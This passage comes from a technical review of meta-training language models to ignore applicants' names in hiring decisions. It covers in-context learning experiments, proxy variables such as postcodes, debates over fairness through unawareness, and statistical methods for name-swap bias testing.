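Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 transformers, varying the number and range of training tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks learned new tasks of the same kind but no others. Only those trained on many varied tasks learned tasks outside the training range. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 32 to 512 training tasks, with models succeeding outside the training range only at the highest numbers. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity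 on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a different measure of diversity and proves that enough diversity lets a model learn tasks that could never have occurred in training.

Training on a thousand ways of sorting CVs might teach a model to ignore names in hiring without affecting how it marks essays or assesses loans, because the training tasks are all similar. Letey and colleagues found that more training tasks lower the error when the test tasks match them well, but can raise it when they match badly. They also found that the closest match is not always best, since with few training tasks the error could be lower if training concentrated more heavily on the features that mattered most in the test tasks.

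A developer can't use these thresholds to work out how many tasks a language model would need. The transformers started from random weights, whereas a pretrained language model can already learn many tasks from its prompt. *MetaICL* and symbol tuning each improved results on new tasks after training on fewer than a hundred datasets. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them.

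### Does the model still read its examples?

A model could also pass a test on new tasks for the wrong reason. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of context examples during finetuning affects the way a model later uses such examples. They used the open models Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The main task was translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil or Lithuanian, with a general and a specialised test set for each language. They also had the models turn questions into database queries, and requests in Spanish, German and French into a formal notation for their meaning.

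Each training prompt contained up to five context examples. In one version, Malu and colleagues chose them at random, as Min and colleagues did for *MetaICL*. In another, they chose the examples most similar to the query. In a third, half of the prompts had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had random ones plus one that was likely to be similar. Malu and colleagues also replaced an example in some prompts with a paraphrase of the query and its correct answer.

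Models trained on random examples gained almost nothing from a closely related example in the prompt. Even with one, they did worse than models finetuned with no context examples. Models trained on similar examples made good use of related ones, but were usually weaker when the prompt contained none. Training on a mixture of random and similar examples was among the best methods in both situations.

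Malu and colleagues used three probes to follow these changes during training:

| Probe | What it measures | Random examples | Similar examples | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | How alike the model's outputs are with random examples and with none | Rose | Lower than the others | Rose, slightly less |
| In-context learning | How closely the output follows the most relevant answers when one example is a paraphrase of the query | Fell steadily | Level or rising | Level or rising |
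| Blind copying | After shuffling the answers among the examples, how closely the output matches one that doesn't belong to the paraphrase | Fell | Higher than the others | Fell |

When asked to translate "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, Llama 3.2 1B, trained on similar examples, instead copied the translation of an example about a fire at a prison in Iraq. The two sentences had only the name "Iraq" in common. A model that copies like this might give an applicant called Beth the label of another applicant called Beth. A developer could discourage this by including training prompts in which the example with the same name has very different qualifications, and the one with similar qualifications has a different name.

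The exact mixture may not matter much. A simple combination of prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones did as well as the full method, except when a very closely related example was available. Without the paraphrases, the two were equivalent.

The decline in the use of context could make meta-training look more successful than it is. Suppose a trained model gives Beth the same label whether or not the names in the examples are correlated with the labels. It may have learned to ignore names, or it may have stopped using the examples. The employer could test this by changing the examples to show that only applicants with at least eight years' experience qualify. Beth has five, so a model that still uses the examples should now reject her.

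The risk depends on the training data. Malu and colleagues finetuned on one kind of task at a time, which a model can learn in its weights without needing the examples. The models in the *MetaICL* and symbol tuning experiments also trained on random examples but became better at learning from context, probably because varied tasks or arbitrary labels made them use the examples. A names dataset made up only of hiring decisions with ordinary labels would be closer to Malu and colleagues' setup. However, their experiments did not include classification, so it is unknown how quickly a model would stop using examples of labelled CVs.

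### Prompts with no examples

When the prompt contains no examples, Beth's name can affect the model's output only through associations in the weights. Good examples don't reliably override these associations. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) varied the number of examples given to Llama 3 8B and whether they followed or contradicted gender stereotypes. The model's occupational biases remained highly correlated with those it had without examples.

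*Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations between bias before and after prompting of at least 0.94 for gender, when models had to work out who a pronoun such as "she" refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the tested prompts for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. A high correlation means that the same occupations or groups remain the most affected, but the biases may still change in size, since halving all of them would leave the correlation unchanged.

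Balanced sets reward the model for weakening stored associations, and some related results suggest that this weakening would carry over to prompts without examples. Gupta and colleagues trained a transformer to detect tumours in sequences of pictures, and it also improved on single pictures. When Malu and colleagues trained models on random examples, the models' outputs with random examples and with no examples became more alike. But some of the training prompts had no examples, which may have contributed to this result. A developer who wants the lesson to hold without examples should also include prompts without examples in training.

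The model might ignore the name and still represent it internally. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line it fell. The model learned from up to 200 examples of each label, either in its prompt or by finetuning, and reached similar accuracy both ways.

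By the middle layers, finetuning had collapsed the model's representations into two clusters, one for each label, and removed most other differences between the inputs. With in-context learning, the representations kept these differences in every layer, and the model also showed stronger tendencies from pretraining, such as judging pairs by which number was larger. Qwen3 8B showed the same contrast in its representations. LoRA, a type of finetuning that trains only a small set of added weights, caused a milder collapse.

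Finetuning on a single hiring task might therefore suppress much of the information about names, if names didn't help predict the labels. If the labels came from a biased recruiter's files, names would help, and training would tend to preserve that information. Meta-training combines the two kinds of learning, and nobody seems to have examined a meta-trained language model's representations in this way. Contrast tasks would discourage the model from discarding names. In a prompt without examples, only the instruction would indicate whether the name matters.

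A developer could also try to transfer good behaviour from prompts with examples to prompts without them. In similar work on facts, Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw conclusions from documents in its prompt, added these conclusions to the finetuning data, and found that the finetuned model generalised much better. For names, the developer would record the model's answers after balanced examples, then train it to give the same answers without them. This can only help if the balanced examples make the answers fairer.

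### Does the lesson survive later finetuning?

Finetuning a meta-trained model on an employer's own files can create a new reliance on irrelevant features. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of reviews, using data with a planted spurious correlation. The model became less accurate on reviews where the correlation was reversed. Telling the model to rely on the correlation in the training prompts, but not in the test prompts, prevented most of this loss.

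Earlier training could, in principle, affect what a model learns later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about famous people, with random aliases in place of their names. Separate statements claimed to identify the person behind each alias. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for true statements and the other only for false ones.

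In the second stage, the model trained only on statements about new people, with no questions. It then answered questions about those people better if their statements had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned. The effect was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models and with smaller training batches.

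Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage caused training on reliable statements to change the weights in a similar direction to training on the matching questions and answers. Learning a new statement would then also improve the model's answers about the person it describes. Their measurements of these directions are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Meta-training might similarly make a model less likely to learn a link between names and labels, but nobody seems to have tested this. The experiments give two reasons for caution. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. When they put the statements in the same prompt as the questions, the model used them within that prompt, but the effect on later learning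 did not appear. Meta-training also puts its examples in the prompt, so it may do little to protect a model from an employer's biased files.

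## When should a name count, and what can stand in for it?

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that changing an applicant's name from Beth to Anna never changes the model's answer. The model could still treat the two groups of applicants differently, because other parts of a CV reveal much of what the name does. It could also fail at tasks in which names matter.

### How a postcode can replace a name

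A proxy is a feature that carries information about another. A name is a proxy because a program can use it to infer a person's gender or ethnicity (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021). Combinations of features, such as someone's browsing history, can also reveal them (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). A model that ignores names therefore loses only one of several clues to an applicant's group.

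Suppose an employer's files contain equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B, who are equally qualified. A biased recruiter approved 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The town has two postcodes, and 80 percent of group A live in the first while 80 percent of group B live in the second. The postcode has no bearing on merit, but it predicts approval:

First postcode: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

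Second postcode: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

If a model ignores names and gives each applicant the approval rate for their postcode, the average for each group is:

Group A: 0.8 × 66% + 0.2 × 54% = 63.6%

Group B: 0.2 × 66% + 0.8 × 54% = 56.4%

So 7.2 of the original 20 points remain. A name-swap test would show no effect, because the postcode stays the same when the name changes.

If the postcode matches the group with probability q, a share (2q − 1)² of the gap remains. This is 36 percent when q is 80 percent, and 64 percent when q is 90 percent. Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. With two clues that each match the group 80 percent of the time and are otherwise unrelated, about 10.6 points of the gap remain.

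Yes-or-no decisions can make the gap larger than it was in the files. If the employer accepts only applicants with a predicted rate above 60 percent, it accepts everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second. It therefore accepts 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, a gap of 60 points. These figures are hypothetical, but people have deliberately used proxies in this way. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) describes redlining, the use of a neutral feature such as postcode as a substitute for race.

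Even if the developer keeps the recruiter's bias out of the training data, an employer may later put the recruiter's decisions in the prompt as examples. A model that has learned to ignore only names could then pick up the link between postcode and approval.

### Should the developer balance proxies too?

The developer could also assign postcodes by coin toss. This should work for a feature that is easy to find and has no bearing on the task. In ordinary text, though, clues to a person's group are scattered. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) notes that names and pronouns tend to appear throughout a biography, and that a language model asked to change the person's group in the text may miss subtle references to it.

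A proxy is harder to deal with when it also carries legitimate information. A postcode, for example, matters if a repair technician has to reach a site within twenty minutes. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more likely to have an accident. Using the colour of the car to set prices overcharges that group, but ignoring it discards evidence about aggressive driving, so careful drivers pay more to cover the aggressive ones.

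The insurer can avoid both problems by taking race into account. Write x for a driver's preference for red, r for race and u for aggressiveness. If

x = a·r + b·u,

then u = (x − a·r)/b. A linear regression on both colour and race can make this subtraction, so its prediction depends only on aggressiveness. A model that ignores the driver's group can't make the correction. A gap in employment may pose the same problem on a CV, since it could be a sign of unreliability but is also common among people who have looked after children.

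This solution depends on knowing what causes what. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to say precisely what changing a person's race would mean. They add that in many situations, one prominent causal definition of fairness permits only an algorithm that makes the same decision about everyone. Balancing every proxy could lead to a similar result, because schools, past jobs and hobbies may all be related to an applicant's group, and a model that ignored all of them would have little left on which to base a decision.

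### The case for and against ignoring group membership

"Fairness through unawareness" means that a program makes decisions without using people's membership of protected groups. Training a model to ignore names is meant to achieve a similar result while leaving the names in the text.

Unawareness is attractive mainly because it is simple. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) notes that it prevents direct bias and is extremely easy to guarantee. That is true of a program that reads a table, since the developer can delete a column, but training a language model to ignore names does not guarantee that it will. Unawareness also fits some legal traditions. In the United States, it addresses "disparate treatment", which includes decisions explicitly based on a protected attribute. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* identifies the same idea in the European Convention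 on Human Rights' ban on discrimination.

The best-known objection to ignoring names is that other features can still act as proxies for group membership. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through "redundant encodings" of group membership among the practices a definition of fairness should rule out. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that unawareness, which means leaving out group attributes, is generally insufficient. Discarding information about groups also makes bias harder to detect, according to the law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms*.

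Another objection is that group membership sometimes carries information that helps the people concerned. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from American survey data on 18,000 people. Patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5 percent. A model that used age and body mass index but not race estimated a risk of 1.15 percent for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, but close to 2 percent of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes. Relying on the model would have denied screening to nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and sent about 9 percent of white patients for screening whose drawbacks probably outweighed its benefits.

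Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue more generally, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. In their example of college admissions, including race in the prediction could make the results both fairer and more efficient.

The most relevant evidence for hiring comes from an experiment with human recruiters. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, studied a French programme that randomly sent firms either anonymous or ordinary CVs. According to J-PAL's summary, *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, the anonymous CVs left out the name, age, gender, address and marital status, so they removed an important proxy as well as the name. The minority candidates were immigrants, children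 of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of other candidates with ordinary CVs, and the gap was 10.7 points wider with anonymous ones.

Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered for the programme may already have treated minority candidates well. Anonymity also kept recruiters from making allowances for weak points in a CV. A recruiter who knows that an applicant grew up in a deprived area might, for example, give less weight to a missing qualification and more to the applicant's persistence.

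These objections don't show that names should count in the bookkeeping example. In the diabetes data, race was linked to the true outcome even among people with the same risk score, but if a CV contains everything relevant and the labels are correct, the name adds nothing. The objections are stronger when the CV is incomplete or its contents mean different things for different applicants. A model that ignores names might then be less fair than one that uses them well, though a developer would have to show that the model does use them well.

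### Tasks that need names

Most texts that contain names have nothing to do with hiring. In "Alice gave the keys to Bruno, who lost them", the names show who did what. If someone changes Bruno to Basil, the answer to "Who lost the keys?" should change too, so a model that gave the same answer to both versions would be wrong.

Other tasks need different information from a name. To pronounce graduates' names correctly, a speech program needs their spelling and often the language they come from, which is a clue to ethnicity. A clerk looking for duplicate records needs to know how rare a name is. If one person in 1,000 has a name, finding it on two records multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by about 1,000. A librarian who asks what else George Eliot wrote needs the model to use what it has learned about that name. An editor might want the model to ignore the author's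 name when judging a manuscript's quality, but use it to check whether the author and the reviewer of the same manuscript have worked together.

A model that had learned to ignore names in every task could fail at all of these. The bird experiment suggests how badly. When Harutyunyan and colleagues had their transformer classify backgrounds, with the type of bird as the misleading feature, its accuracy was 54.4 percent overall and 9.3 percent in the worst group. A model that kept classifying birds would score about 50 percent overall and 0 percent in the worst group. The weak background signal in the image embeddings probably explains part of the failure.

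Contrast tasks, in which the name decides the answer, are meant to prevent this. The best evidence that they could work comes from *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), which used simple sentences with two features, either of which could determine the label. In "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio", the label might depend on whether the sentence contains a proper noun or on whether it contains a negation. Other pairs of features combined a human subject with an indoor location, and a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun.

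After finetuning on only 272 prompts, each with 4 to 20 examples, the original GPT-3 became as good at working out which feature mattered as a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The finetuning prompts used two of the three pairs of features, and the test used the third. Finetuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement.

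This training resembles a mixture of balanced sets and contrast tasks, since each feature decided the label in some prompts and varied freely in others. The experiment suggests a model can learn to look for the relevant feature, not just to avoid a particular one. But the sentences came from templates, and the feature tested was whether a sentence contained a name, not which group the name suggested.

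Deciding when a group matters is harder for models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions about pairs of groups. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between the groups. One such question is whether a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, which did almost perfectly on existing fairness tests, rarely scored above 75 percent on the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always made models worse at the questions where the groups differ. Instructions to pay more attention to differences improved those answers, but also led models to distinguish between groups where they shouldn't.

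Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, instead finetuned Llama 3 8B to judge whether answering a question required recognising a difference between groups. Its accuracy rose from 39.0 to 68.8 percent. Almost all of the gain came from questions where the groups should be treated alike, on which accuracy rose from 11.3 to 72.6 percent, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 65 percent. Some of the improvement came from answering in a usable format, because more than a quarter of the original model's answers were refusals or otherwise unusable.

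Many of the questions are also rewordings of the same scenarios, so familiarity may have helped the model. The share of appropriate answers to 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education rose from 39.8 to 77.5 percent, which is better evidence that the model learned something general. The first round of training improved the model's judgements but also made some of its explanations more prejudiced. For example, it correctly answered that a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates, but gave the reason that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. A further round of training on safer explanations reduced such cases by 72.6 percent.

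Newer models still have trouble with this judgement. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether a question called for different treatment, as half of the questions did, and then answer it. GPT-5.6 Luna decided that 97 percent of the questions about affirmative action called for different treatment, but only 11 percent of those about cultural appropriation. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct decision, the final answers barely improved on two of the four sets of questions. Knowing that a feature matters and using it correctly therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and contrast tasks would need to train both.

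A pair of contrasting examples in the prompt helped GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.1, another large model, but two small Qwen models did worse with the pair than with no examples. This is a reason to test contrast tasks separately on each size of model. Most of the questions in this comparison are more contentious than whether a name matters for pronunciation, so they may exaggerate the difficulty.

### Who decides which feature is the right one?

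Contrast tasks can teach a model to look for evidence of which feature matters, but some prompts, such as the employer's six examples, contain none. Tamkin and colleagues compared their models with an ideal learner, which can only guess until an example separates the two features. Human participants also guessed when the instructions didn't name the feature, except that they always picked negation, apparently because they found it more noticeable. Their expectations determined their choice when the examples didn't.

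More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in two colours. The data combine two settings in equal parts, without any indication of which picture came from which:

| What matches the label | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

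These figures fit two opposite accounts. Shape may be the intended feature, matching the label 75 percent of the time in both settings, while colour matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. Or colour may be the intended feature, matching 85 percent of the time in both, while shape matches 80 percent in one and 70 percent in the other. Both accounts produce the same combined data, so no method can tell from the data which is true. Lin and colleagues prove that for any such mixture of data, a different choice of intended features would have produced the same mixture.

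They also built both versions and tested several methods on pictures where the unintended feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time. One method that tries to infer the settings itself was 67.2 percent accurate when shape was the intended feature and 17.8 percent accurate when colour was. Ordinary training was 14.5 percent accurate for shape and 80.1 percent for colour. A method that was told which setting each picture came from did well on both, with 66.4 percent for shape and 84.7 percent for colour.

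Knowing which setting each example comes from helps because the intended feature is the one whose link to the label stays the same across settings. This may not be enough for names, because recruiters at every firm may be equally biased. Someone has to judge that the name shouldn't count. Harutyunyan and colleagues likewise conclude that a learner generally needs labels identifying the misleading feature when all the examples come from one setting.

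Dwork and colleagues make this judgement an explicit part of their definition of fairness. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task, and let M(x) be the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x. A fair program must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If Anna and Beth differ only in name and postcode, and neither matters for the job, d is 0 and they must have the same chance of being accepted. The rule therefore covers proxies too, but only if somebody supplies d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

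In meta-training, the developer makes this judgement by choosing which answers to reward. A user with a different task in mind has to say so in the prompt. Si and colleagues used their ambiguous examples to test how well this works. Without any guidance, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 used the less usual feature, such as length or punctuation, for 30.5 percent of the queries on average. An instruction to use that feature raised the figure to 54.7 percent, and adding explanations to the examples raised it to 64.3 percent. Examples that separated the two features raised it to only 51.6 percent.

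Guidance worked least well when the model already had a strong preference for the other feature. Newer models probably follow instructions better, but training a model to prefer qualifications over names would strengthen that kind of preference. A user whose task depends on the name might then find it harder to make the model use it.

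## How would its effects be measured?

A developer who had meta-trained a model to ignore names would need several tests, because each one misses some failures. For example, a model that accepts every applicant passes a name swap test, and a model that no longer uses its context examples passes a test of whether it picks up false patterns from them. Researchers have used most of these tests on other models, but nobody seems to have run them on a model meta-trained to ignore names.

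### The name swap test

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each, one with a name from group A and one with a name from group B. The context examples stay the same, and their names are balanced. In 40 pairs the model accepts only the group A version, in 20 it accepts only the group B version, and in the other 940 it makes the same decision twice. Then

flip rate = (40 + 20) / 1,000 = 6%

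net difference = (40 − 20) / 1,000 = 2 percentage points in favour of group A

If the model had no preference between the groups, each of the 60 flips would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. The 95 percent confidence interval for the net difference runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the test is good evidence of a gap but only a rough measure of its size.

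z depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 250 pairs and the same rates, z would be only 1.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 had almost the same rates in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, but z was about 13.7 because there were 24,024 pairs. Of these, 953 flipped in favour of White names and 443 in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job advertisement, so the pairs were not fully independent. They therefore also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements, which did not change their main conclusions.

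The net difference misses flips that cancel out, as many of GPT-3.5's did. The flip rate counts these cases but doesn't show which group benefits. Neither measure detects a change in the model's confidence that leaves the decision the same.

Measuring the change in answer probability also detects shifts too small to change the answer. Researchers usually express this change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which changes no decision but lowers the log-odds by 1.2. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject of a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. The model was usually so confident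 that a shift of this size did not change its answer.

The log-odds are better for detecting an effect, and the decisions for judging whether it matters. But some companies don't reveal their models' answer probabilities, and log-odds don't suit open-ended answers. In those cases, the researcher can run each prompt many times and compare how often the model gives each answer.

The order of the possible answers can affect a model's choice more than the name does. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models on questions about stereotypes. Most of the models were built to pick from a list of options instead of writing text. Swapping two options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of choices, depending on the model. A researcher who lists "qualified" and "not qualified" in the prompt should run both orders and average the log-odds.

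The CVs also need to include borderline cases. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models put every candidate on the shortlist, so there was no difference in outcomes to measure.

### How many flips would happen anyway?

Some of the 60 flips may be unrelated to the name's group. Language models' output is often partly random, so the same prompt can produce different decisions. Before interpreting the 6 percent, the researcher needs to measure the noise floor, which is the flip rate when the name's group stays the same.

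The simplest way to measure how much a model's decisions vary by chance is to run the same prompt repeatedly. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Instability Floors* with six models that made a series of decisions about invented patients. Depending on the model, 2.5 to 23.7 percent of decisions differed between two identical runs. For their main model, the figure was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Using a single estimate of chance variation for all decisions would therefore be misleading.

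Many systems have a temperature setting that controls this randomness. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely next token. Using zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over the internet still gave different answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. The researcher should use the same setting as the employer and measure the floor even at zero.

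Subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give the size of the name's effect. Suppose the model accepts a CV with probability p_A under a group A name and p_B under a group B name. The chance that two runs with the same name disagree is 2p(1 − p). As Bellibatlu and colleagues show, the chance that two runs with different names disagree is

average of the two floors + (p_A − p_B)².

If p_A is 0.55 and p_B is 0.45, each floor is 49.5 percent and the expected flip rate is 50.5 percent. A 10-point disadvantage for group B adds only one point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness. The net difference would be the full 10 points, which makes it much better at detecting a small bias that always favours the same group.

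In the example with 1,000 CVs, suppose the floor was 5 percent. The remaining 1 percent would be the average squared effect of the name, which means a typical effect of 10 points on an individual CV. Since the net difference is only 2 points, the name would help group A on some CVs and group B on others. But a small error in the floor would change this estimate considerably, so the researcher would need many repeated runs with both names.

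Researchers can also swap names within a group, for example Anna for Alice, to test whether the model is reacting to the group or just to a different name, which repeated runs can't show. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) did this with descriptions of emergency patients. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its urgency rating in 12.0 percent of cases when the patient's gender and name were swapped, and in 9.9 percent when the name was replaced with another of the same gender and race. Comparing only these rates would understate the effect of gender, because when the gender swap changed a rating, the model rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man.

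In their results for Gemini 3 Flash, replacing names with others of the same gender and race changed 18.5 percent of ratings, while the full gender swap changed 11.7 percent. But they ran the two tests through different hosting services, and apparently compared the ratings from one service with original ratings from the other. All three tests of this kind gave between 18.0 and 19.2 percent, so the change of service may explain much of the result. Every version of a prompt should go through the same system, in random order.

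Paraphrasing the prompt provides another baseline. On 919 medical questions, Yang, Levy and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1 percent when they paraphrased a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study that had found effects of gender and writing style in two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, changing gender or style had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrases changed about the same share of the text as the swaps did, which made the comparison fairer because larger rewordings change more answers.

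*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses twenty random word substitutions per case as a baseline. Substitutions are easier to produce than paraphrases but can leave a sentence that makes no sense. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. Even with a perfect baseline, changing a name might cause no more flips than paraphrasing, yet most of those flips could disadvantage the same group. Researchers should therefore test the direction of the flips as well as their number.

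### Strengthening the link between names and labels

The name swap test with balanced examples mainly measures associations in the weights. To measure whether the model picks up a pattern from its prompt, the researcher can vary how well the names in the context examples predict the labels. If eight of sixteen examples are labeled qualified and each group supplies eight of the names, the names can match the labels in 8 cases (no link), 10, 12, 14 or all 16 (a perfect link).

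Each query appears once with a name that suggests the correct answer and once with a name that suggests the wrong one. The main result is a graph of accuracy on the misleading queries as the link between names and answers in the prompt's examples gets stronger. If the model ignores names, the line stays flat. The researcher should run the series twice, first with group A as the mostly qualified group and then with group B, because otherwise a preference the model already had for one group could look like a pattern learned from the prompt.

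Comparing results on each query with and without the misleading name helps show how much harm the name does. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find the features that text classifiers rely on. It compares how often a classifier wrongly gives the label linked to a feature when the feature is present with how often it gives that label when the feature is absent.

Testing several strengths of the irrelevant cue is worthwhile because its effect may not grow steadily. In the prompts that Tang and colleagues tested, an irrelevant sentence did more harm when it appeared in one of eight examples than when it appeared in four. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), models learned during training to use a search tool on mathematics problems because a cue in the prompt had been linked to searching. They learned this when the link held in at least 80 percent of the training examples, but the effect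 largely disappeared at 70 percent and below. A researcher who tested only balanced and perfectly linked prompts would miss a threshold like this.

How the researcher picks the examples may also matter. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which Llama 8B made predictions from census data. When the examples resembled the query, changing the share of positive examples for men and women changed how often the model gave each group a positive prediction. There was no clear trend when the examples were random. The names experiment should test both similar and random examples.

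The graph can't be read on its own, because a flat line could also mean that the model has stopped using the examples. The researcher can check this by changing the rule the examples follow, for instance so that only applicants with eight years' experience qualify. The most likely explanations are then:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| As the link strengthens, accuracy falls on misleading queries and rises on the others | The model follows the names in the examples |
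| The same group is at a disadvantage at every strength, whichever group the examples favour | The model has a stored association |
| Accuracy stays level, but the model doesn't follow the changed rule | The model has stopped using the examples |
| Accuracy stays level, and the model follows the changed rule | The model ignores the names but still learns from the examples |

Several of these can happen at once, so the researcher should also report worst-group accuracy at each strength of the link between names and labels. Results for a perfect link should be analyzed separately, because they only measure which feature the model prefers by default. When the link is weaker, some examples go against it, and the model could infer from them that qualifications predict the labels better than names do.

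### Prompts without examples

Many employers will only describe the job and ask for a decision, so the name swap test also has to cover prompts without examples. Examples can improve a model's answers without making an irrelevant feature less influential. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports how often a Llama model with 70 billion weights wrongly inferred drug use from medical notes. Without examples, it did so for 66.2 percent of notes that mentioned drinking and 28.8 percent of notes that recorded no drinking. With three examples, the figures were 48.3 and 11.7 percent. Both error rates fell, but the gap between them barely changed, from 37.4 to 36.6 percentage points. Measuring only the errors in notes that mentioned drinking would have wrongly suggested that the examples made the model rely less on drinking.

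### New names and other signs of a person's group

The names held out of training could come from an existing list. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, with 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. A developer could train on 30 names from each combination and test on the other ten, or keep a whole group for testing.

New names from a group seen in training are probably an easy test. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of names that hardly overlapped. The lists changed the models' answers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. A trained model that passes a test with new names may have learned something about groups of names, but it could still react to other signs of the same group.

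Tests can reach very different conclusions depending on how they signal a user's race or gender. Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race or gender through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label such as "Black male". For race, they also rewrote requests in African American English. The right advice never depended on the user's race or gender.

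For both race and gender, at least two of these cues pointed clearly in opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. For race, this meant that one cue suggested the model favoured Black users and another that it favoured White users. A researcher who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the one most cues supported in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

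One reason is that some cues hardly reveal the user's group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from an explicit label. It identified them 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2 percent of the time from earlier conversations. Cues also change other things about a text, such as how hard it is to read. OLMo 2 never recognised a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other two models' advice.

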